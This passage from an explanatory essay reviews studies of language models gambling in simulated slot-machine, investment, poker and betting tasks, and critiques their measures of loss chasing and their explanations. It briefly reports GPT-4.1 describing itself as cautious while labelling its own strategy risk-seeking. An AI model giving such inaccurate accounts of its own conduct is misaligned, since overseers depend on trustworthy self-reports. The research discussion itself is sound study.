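| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 9.5% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

All six models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their bets than when every bet was $10. But a player who bets $10 at a time has to lose at least ten times to lose $100, and no model averaged ten bets per game under that rule. In many games, the two GPT models didn't bet at all. A single $100 bet, by contrast, ends the game 70% of the time. About two-fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies under free choice came on a large first bet, which can't have been an attempt to win back a loss.

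### Measuring loss chasing

Loss chasing, betting more to recover what one has lost, is one of the clinical signs of problem gambling. Lee and colleagues measured it by the share of the balance that the model bet. After each loss, they took

max(0, (next share − last share) / last share)

and averaged the results. After a single loss, the share rose by an average of 58% when models chose their bets, compared with 10% when every bet was $10. They also measured the average share bet and how often a model bet at least half its balance. Models did the latter on about a fifth of their bets when they were free to choose.

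The share of the balance a player bets can rise without any chasing. A player who bets $10 out of $100, loses and bets $10 again has gone from 10% to 11.1%, a rise of 11%. With $20 bets the rise is 25%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the measure as exposure to risk after a loss. The measure also counts falls as zero, so inconsistent betting looks like chasing. A player who picks 10% or 20% of the balance at random each time would score 25% on average, because the share doubles one time in four and the halvings don't count. Some of the 58% is probably real chasing, but we can't tell how much from this measure.

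A researcher could easily test this more directly by showing a model a balance of $60 after a series of losses, and the same balance in a game that began with $60. If the model bets more in the first case, only the history of losses can explain the difference.

### The same maximum bet

Free choice also allowed larger bets, so Lee and colleagues ran a further test in which both betting rules had the same maximum, set at $10, $30, $50 or $70. Under one rule the model had to bet the maximum every time, and under the other it could bet any amount up to the maximum. They tested three models, using the prompt with all five additions. On average, models with a choice went bankrupt more often at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

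Some of this gap again comes from refusing to play. At the $70 maximum, GPT-4o-mini bet in only 36% of the games with a fixed stake, and it never bet again after losing. Gemini gives a better comparison because it played every game under both rules. It went bankrupt in 20% of games with the fixed stake and 62% of games where it could choose its stake. Its average bet was smaller when it could choose ($48 against $65), but it made about twice as many bets per game, so it bet more in total. When Lee and colleagues compared games with the same total amount bet, the gap narrowed but didn't disappear.

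They then gave LLaMA more control over its bets, one step at a time. It went bankrupt in 2% of games when the game set the stake at $70, 5% when the model chose one stake of up to $70 for the whole game, and 85% when the model could choose a new stake up to that limit every round. Raising the maximum to $100 made no further difference.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the freedom to revise a bet raises bankruptcy because it allows loss chasing. Their figures fit a simpler description at least as well: LLaMA kept playing. When it could revise its bet, it bet less on average ($31, compared with $68 under the fixed stake) but played about 16 rounds instead of one. After losing $70, a model has $30 left, and under the fixed rule it would have to bet all of it to continue. LLaMA usually stopped at that point. In the main experiment, with bets fixed at $10, it had continued after its first loss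 94% of the time, which suggests that it usually stops because it would have to risk all its remaining money, not because the stake is fixed.

In a separate run, LLaMA went bankrupt in 6% of fixed-stake games and 82% of games with revisable bets. It bet in only 56 of the 100 fixed-stake games, but even among those, about 11% ended in bankruptcy, far below 82%. Gemma went bankrupt in 1% of fixed-stake games and 15% of games with revisable bets. This smaller gap depends more on refusals to bet, because Gemma bet in only 21 fixed-stake games and went bankrupt in one of them, or about 5%.

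### Setting a target

A second task, which Lee and colleagues call an investment game, tested the effect of goals. In each round, the model could stop or choose one of three gambles. In the version for LLaMA and Gemma, one gamble paid 1.8 times the stake half the time, another paid 3.6 times a quarter of the time, and the third paid 9 times a tenth of the time. All three lose 10% of the stake on average, and the third has the same odds as the imaginary slot machine described at the start.

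Asking models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. An instruction to maximise reward had no such effect. The increase came mostly from the four commercial models. It was 0.3 percentage points for Gemma and 3.7 for LLaMA. Models with a target also chose the riskiest gamble more often.

That choice can make sense for a player who takes the target seriously. Someone who starts with $100, bets $10 at a time and must reach $200 has about a 37% chance with the riskiest gamble but only about 7% with the safest. Smaller steps require more bets, and the house takes its 10% from each. A player with this goal should therefore take large risks, but will still go broke more often than not. The mistake is adopting such a goal, though the prompt called for one.

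By a strict count, the models raised their targets during play in 25–37% of games. This is harder to defend, because a rising target gives a player no point at which to stop.

### Inside two of the models

LLaMA and Gemma are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and inspect their internal activity. Lee and colleagues first tried to predict betting from that activity just before each decision. After they removed the effects of the balance and the round number, the activity explained about 17% of the remaining variation in the share bet at the slot machine for Gemma and 11% for LLaMA.

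They also tried to change the bets by subtracting the average internal activity before unusually small bets from the average before unusually large ones. Adding this pattern as the models made new decisions made both models bet more. Removing it reduced Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%. However, adding the pattern that best predicted betting from a small set of features had no effect.

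These results show that part of the model's internal state helps set the size of its bets, but not that the model has anything like a craving. A cautious model that bet only when the odds were good would also need an internal state that set its bets, and the same method could probably find and change it.

### Newer models

The six models were small or old by late 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with current models, but two studies from 2026 tested more capable models on other kinds of betting.

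Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play poker, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 played about 45% of hands, while the most cautious models played about 20%. When the researchers cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100, most models played fewer hands, whereas a desperate gambler might play more. But the models saw only the current state of the game, with no record of earlier hands, so they couldn't have chased losses. The researchers also told them in the prompt that the task wasn't gambling.

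In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had models bet on a season of English football, with detailed statistics and real bookmakers' odds. Every model lost money on average over five attempts, and several were ruined at least once. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average loss of 8%. The models were told to make the money grow and had to bet at least a penny on every match day, so their losses are evidence of poor judgement more than of an urge to gamble. Grady and colleagues found that the models adapted badly when their strategies failed and made too little allowance for errors in their own estimates.

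### Similar behaviour, different mechanism

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour and don't claim that the models crave anything. They chose measures that match clinical criteria, such as losing control of bet size and chasing losses. A model and a human gambler can meet the same criteria for different reasons, and at least one important reason can't apply to both.

A gambler's prediction errors alter connections in the brain during play. In a language model, training sets the numerical strengths of the connections, called weights, and these stayed fixed throughout the games. Before each decision, the program sent the model a text with its balance and the results so far. None of this carried over to the next game, so the model began its last game exactly as it began its first. Rats with a history of unpredictable rewards, by contrast, still responded differently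 to amphetamine later.

A model with fixed weights can still respond to the results listed in its prompt, and it might even calculate something like a prediction error from them to choose its next bet. Lee and colleagues didn't look for such a signal. Any such signal could affect only the game in progress and couldn't gradually build up a desire to gamble, as prediction errors may do in a person.

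Prediction errors did shape the model during training, which consists largely of adjusting the weights to reduce errors in predicting text. Any tendency to keep betting could have started there. A habit might likewise outlast the errors that helped form it.

The difference in mechanism matters for what would make a player stop. Mollie, the video poker player, knew her chances but kept playing. Lee and colleagues told the models in the prompt that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is the best choice. When the models could change their bets, this warning cut Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to zero and LLaMA's from 82% to 47%.

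### Imitation, poor reasoning or training

If prediction errors during play don't drive the models to bet, they may be imitating people. Their training text includes many stories about gamblers, and the slot-machine prompt placed them in a casino and included a count of their consecutive losses. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that three losses in a row suggested "a potential cold streak", as a human player might.

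Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4.1's play depended heavily on the character it was given. It played about one round per game as a rich person with $10,000 and 37 as a poor person with $50, out of a maximum of 50. Dubedy suggests that the model may be completing a stereotype, but it may have been following instructions, because the rich character was instructed to avoid unnecessary risk and the poor one to take calculated risks. The model also described itself as cautious in hundreds of rounds in which it labelled its own strategy risk-seeking, so its reported feelings are a poor guide to why it bet.

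Lee and colleagues tested whether models imitate other players by adding an example game to the prompt, in which a player either bet cautiously or kept raising the stakes. They ran three commercial models under two betting rules each, and the example made a clear difference only for Gemini when it could choose its bets freely. Gemini went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the escalating one. That result is uncertain because a mistake in the examples made the escalating player look somewhat more successful. LLaMA and Gemma behaved almost identically after either example.

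The researchers conclude that imitation explains little of the gap between fixed and free betting. Their test supports only the narrower claim that most of these models didn't copy a player they had just read about. A model could ignore that one example and still behave like the thousands of gamblers in its training text. The second task gives some evidence that the models weren't only imitating casino gamblers, since models still went bankrupt when given an investment prompt that didn't mention a casino. A better test would present the slot machine as an abstract choice between numbers, with the same odds and history.

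Poor reasoning about stakes could produce the same losses. *KellyBench* takes its name from a formula for the share of one's money to bet in order to make it grow fastest in the long run:

share = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

where p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per dollar on a win. On Lee's machine, p is 0.3 and r is 2, so the result is −0.05 and the player should bet nothing. A player who thinks the chance is 40% would get 0.1 and bet $10 out of $100. An error of ten percentage points is therefore enough to turn a refusal into steady betting.

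But even when the prompt gave both the payout and the odds, LLaMA went bankrupt in 79% of games with free choice, Claude 3.5 Haiku in 32% and GPT-4o-mini in 25%. Among prompts with the same number of additions, giving both numbers lowered the bankruptcy rate by only 5 to 8 percentage points. The models apparently either failed to work out that the game was a bad bet or didn't act on it. Telling them that it was a bad bet had a large effect, which fits this explanation, although they may have stopped because the prompt implied that they should.

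The least tested possibility is that the behaviour comes from habits learned in training. After learning to predict text, models are usually trained further with rewards for responses that people or programs rate highly. Rong and colleagues suggest that this training, together with safety training, could make some models bolder and others more cautious. A model rewarded for carrying out tasks might treat quitting immediately as failing to do what the user wanted. *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes the behaviour to similarities between gambling and the way developers optimise models. It reports less gambling-like behaviour after training that penalises losses more heavily. This shows that training can change the behaviour, but not that ordinary training caused it.

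Poor reasoning is the best-supported explanation so far, at least for Gemini and Gemma, which almost stopped going bankrupt once the prompt spelled out the conclusion. Additions to the prompt also had a large effect. Across four of the models, the bankruptcy rate with free choice rose from 11.5% with none of the five additions to 59% with all of them.

The developers of LLaMA and Gemma also released earlier versions trained only to predict text, so researchers could test whether the betting behavior comes from imitation or from later training. They could give both versions the same slot machine task. If the earlier versions also keep betting until they are broke, the tendency probably comes from human text. If they stop sooner, the later training is a more likely cause.
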